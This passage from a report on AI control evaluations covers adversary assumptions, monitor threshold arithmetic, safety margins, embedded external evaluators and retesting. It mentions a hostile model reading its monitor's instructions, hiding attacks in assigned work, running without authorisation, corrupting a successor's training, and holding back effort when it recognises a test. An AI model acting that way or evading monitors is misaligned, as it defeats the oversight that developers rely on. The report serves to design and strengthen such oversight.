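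The requirement to match misuse actors suits human attackers better than a hostile model, whose abilities don't depend on what criminals can afford. The requirement to match the expected context is more useful for control evaluations because the context determines which files, tools and compute a hostile model would have.

### The cost of each mistake

A developer that assumes too weak an adversary will approve bad safeguards. Assuming too strong an adversary also causes problems, because a monitor that has to catch subtler attacks will usually flag more harmless actions. Shah and colleagues note that misuse monitoring can flag too many innocent requests, slow a system down or cost too much to run.

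A simple model from signal detection theory shows how quickly these costs can grow. Suppose the monitor gives every action a suspicion score. Scores for harmless actions follow a bell curve, and scores for attacks follow an identical curve shifted upwards by d standard deviations. A more skilled attacker makes its actions look more ordinary, which lowers d. To miss only 5% of attacks, the developer has to set the threshold 1.645 standard deviations below the average attack. The share of harmless actions flagged is then

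1 − Φ(d − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The table applies this to a system that takes 100,000 harmless actions a day. Each reviewer works eight hours and spends two minutes on each flagged action. The values of d are illustrative.

| Assumed adversary | d | Harmless actions flagged per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 4 | 930 | 4 |
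| Matched, with a margin | 3.5 | 3,200 | 13 |
| Strongest | 2 | 36,000 | 150 |

If the developer sets the threshold for the matched adversary and the real one has a d of 3.5, the monitor will miss 13% of attacks instead of 5%. If the real one has a d of 2, the monitor will miss 64%. Nine extra reviewers would protect the developer against a modest error about the adversary's skill, but protecting against a large error would take about 150 reviewers and interrupt more than a third of the system's work.

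Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. If there is a 1% chance that the system will attempt an attack with a d of 2, lowering the threshold to account for it would reduce the overall chance of a missed attack by about 0.6 percentage points. This would be worthwhile only if the harm were at least 170 times as bad as the extra reviewers and delays. That could easily be true of an attack that let a model escape its developer's control, but probably not of a bug in an internal tool.

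A developer that can't afford the extra reviewers may have to restrict the system's tools or not deploy it at all. This can also reduce safety. Shah and colleagues expect that AI systems may need to do more safety research if progress accelerates, so a needlessly severe test could delay work that would make later systems safer.

### Using both approaches

The two approaches often lead to the same decision. If a weak red team with realistic access beats the safeguard, a stronger one could too, and testers can stop there. If the strongest available attacker beats a deliberately weakened safeguard but fails against the full one, the developer has less need to estimate how strong the real adversary is. The choice matters most when the strongest attacker succeeds and a weaker one fails.

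It makes sense to treat the adversary's resources differently from its ability. A developer decides which files a system can open, how much computation it gets for a task, whether it can query the monitor and what happens after an alarm. The red team can work under the same conditions, provided the developer has checked that its controls enforce them. The developer cannot observe the system's full ability, and the system might conceal it, so the red team should be as capable as elicitation can make it, even if it works under an ordinary token limit.

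### Setting a safety margin

Testers can build in a safety margin by giving the red team extra advantages. For misuse tests, Shah and colleagues suggested full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds. But knowledge adds a margin only if the real adversary would lack it. A coding agent that works on its developer's own software may have read the monitor's instructions, so full knowledge is realistic in a test of that agent, and the margin has to come from somewhere else.

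The developer can also set a stricter pass mark, and Panfilov and colleagues' formula for jailbreaks suggests roughly how much stricter it might need to be. Suppose the developer tolerates a 5% success rate and tests with an attacker that scores 80% on the exam used in the formula, but thinks the real adversary could be equivalent to one that scores 95%. Under the formula, the stronger attacker's odds of success would be about 15 times as high. To keep the stronger attacker's success rate below 5%, the developer would need the tested attacker's rate to be below about 0.35%. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 850 independent attempts without a success, compared with 60 for the original tolerance. Nobody has shown that the formula holds for monitors, but a 15-point gap between attackers could plausibly require a much larger margin than most developers would guess.

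Developers can also express a margin as time or computation. Shah and colleagues describe this practice for dangerous capabilities, where developers choose a test result that would show a model is still some distance from a threshold, measured in months or in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computation. A control evaluation could do something similar by making today's attacker resemble a later model. AISI thinks elicitation experiments are a promising low-cost way to forecast future capabilities. A safeguard that holds against a heavily assisted attacker today may therefore hold for a while against unassisted successors.

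*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* proposes estimating a model's probable ceiling by extrapolating from its observed performance, based on how fast elicitation techniques have improved in the past. For arguments that a model is too weak to be dangerous in cyber attacks, the *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) instead recommends conservative thresholds to offset imperfect elicitation. A sample safety framework from METR (2025), based partly on the EU's Code, calls for "appropriate safety margins", but there is no established way to calculate them. Shah and colleagues say that methods for turning stress tests into a number that clearly determines whether to deploy are underdeveloped.

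### From outside attackers to a model facing its own monitor

Much of the evidence about strong attackers comes from people and programs that attack a model from outside. A hostile AI system would be in a different position.

| | Outside attacker | AI system facing its own monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Often has to infer how the safeguards work | May be able to read internal code and documents |
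| Feedback | Usually sees whether an attack worked | May never learn which actions the monitor flagged |
| Practice | Can rehearse on the public product | Needs a copy of the monitor or a good imitation |
| Cost of being caught | May lose an account | May cause the withdrawal of every copy |

Outsiders usually get more feedback and practice, and lose less when they fail, so outside tests may overstate the risk from a hostile system. But the system has the advantages of internal knowledge and legitimate access, and that access lets it hide an attack in work its developer asked for. An outsider's success rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the system's. The system's chances also depend, under the retry formula, on how often it triggers an alarm, which many outside tests don't measure.

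Some weaknesses probably carry over from agents to monitors. A monitor built on a language model has to read text that a possible adversary wrote, just as an agent does when it opens a stranger's email. If such models handle hostile text badly in one setting, testers have good reason to check the other. But an outsider usually wants the model to do something, while a saboteur needs the monitor to overlook something, and a method that achieves one may not achieve the other.

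Testers could measure how well a monitor's results against outside attackers predict its results against an insider by running both kinds of attack on the same monitors. Suppose ten of 20 monitors withstand the outside attackers. Seven of those ten, and two of the other ten, withstand an AI red team that plays the insider. A monitor's estimated chance of passing the insider test would then be 45% overall, but 70% if it had passed the outside test. Because the 70% estimate comes from only ten monitors, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 93%.

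Even this comparison assumes that the model playing the insider tries to succeed, as contestants competing for prizes do. A model that recognises the test may not try, so Apollo Research (2026) concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access to models.

### What testers need access to

Testers can match a hostile system's knowledge only if they find out what the system could learn. They may need to read the code and documentation and talk to the people who run the safeguards. The EU's Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or the signatory cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists some of the access that evaluators should get, including access to the model's internal activity, its written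 reasoning and the versions with the fewest safety mitigations.

Many evaluators have had much less access. Even Apollo Research, METR and CAISI lack the model access they need, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the finished model shortly before its release, by which time the company might have used it internally for months. During those months, a hostile model could have started running without authorisation inside the company or tried to corrupt its successor's training. Apollo Research proposes embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within a company with the same access as its employees.

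Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that two outside testers with deep access found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring within three weeks. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting production, but METR has not evaluated that claim.

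In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess specific claims, including that strong red-teaming does not lead models to subvert their safeguards. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this design, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly. In a control evaluation, a suitable claim might be that an attacker with certain permissions gets past the monitor less than 5% of the time.

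One objection to embedded evaluators is that they depend too much on the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent and has no authority Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Apollo Research agrees that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

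The access may also be narrower than the name suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

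Embedded testers may still tell the public more than independent testers with poor access. Suppose an independent team finds a flaw in 30% of weak safeguards and publishes every one, while an embedded team finds a flaw in 90% but can publish only 60% of its findings. The public would hear about 54% of weak safeguards from the embedded team and 30% from the independent one. It would learn less from the embedded team only if the company suppressed more than two-thirds of that team's findings. Readers have some protection if the embedded team has the right to disclose what it had to leave out, because they can then treat a report with many gaps as weaker evidence.

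Developers and evaluators can also both have good reasons for secrecy. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that developers have privacy and security concerns, while evaluators need to keep their held-out tests private. If a developer could study a red team's planned attacks, it could tune the monitor to stop those attacks and few others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments cannot replace internal testing, because a company's own teams know its systems best.

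Testers with deep access can still play an adversary that knows less than they do. They can study everything, work out what a hostile system could have learned, and run some attacks using only that knowledge and others using full knowledge. The difference between the two success rates would show how much the safeguard relies on secrecy.

### What a report should state about its adversary

Readers need enough detail to judge whether the tested adversary was at least as dangerous as the one they worry about. The table gives entries from an invented evaluation of a monitor for coding agents.

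| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get a working security flaw through code review |
| Knowledge | Could read the monitor's instructions but not its scores |
| Attacker | The deployed model, fine-tuned on 200 demonstrations, with two human planners |
| Effort | 15 working days of preparation and up to 2 million tokens per task |
| Attempts | Six independent campaigns of up to 50 tasks, each ending at the first confirmed alarm |
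| Evidence of skill | Beat a deliberately weakened monitor in 18 of 20 campaigns |
| Margin | Twice the usual token limit for the deployed agent |
| Not tested | Cooperation between several copies of the model |

The report should also explain why the testers chose these conditions. If the limit of 2 million tokens came from the testers' budget and not from the threat model, the true risk could be higher than the measured one.

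The *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends that testers document the elicitation process and submit the report, with transcripts of runs, to independent review. Transcripts would let a reviewer see whether a failed attacker came close or misunderstood the task. A developer can leave working attacks out of the public version and still show them to reviewers. Testers should also report techniques that did not help, as AISI's researchers do internally, because a long list of failed methods is better evidence of a thorough search than one successful prompt.

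### When to test again

A result can go out of date even if nobody changes the monitor. AISI suggests testing again when a model exceeds the previous state of the art on general benchmarks, when developers make significant changes to a deployed system, and when outside advances help users draw out new abilities. Changes to the system include new tools, fine-tuning for a specialised field and a longer context window, which lets a model read more text at once. A control evaluation should also be repeated when the developer cuts the number of reviewers, since it may then have to raise the alarm threshold.

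Outside advances are easy to miss because they don't require any action by the developer. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* notes that elicitation techniques improve so quickly that lasting rules for how much elicitation is enough are hard to write. A red team that used the best methods in January might be well below the standard by December.

A safety margin gives the developer a more specific trigger for testing again, because the old result stops applying once a model uses up the margin. If a developer has allowed for a fourfold increase in effective compute, and its models' effective compute triples every six months, the margin would last less than eight months. If the developer released a model after three months with five times the original effective compute, it would need to test again then.

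Under the EU's Code, signatories carry out lighter evaluations at trigger points they define in advance, for example by time, training computation, stage of development, inference computation or what the model can access. The results, along with serious incidents, can lead to a full assessment. Signatories must also review their whole safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, such as near misses, weakened safeguards or material changes in a model's capabilities or tendencies.

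A light retest might replay the old attacks against the new system. If they succeed more often than before, the developer has an immediate reason to run a full evaluation. If they still fail, the result is much less informative, as with any static attack.
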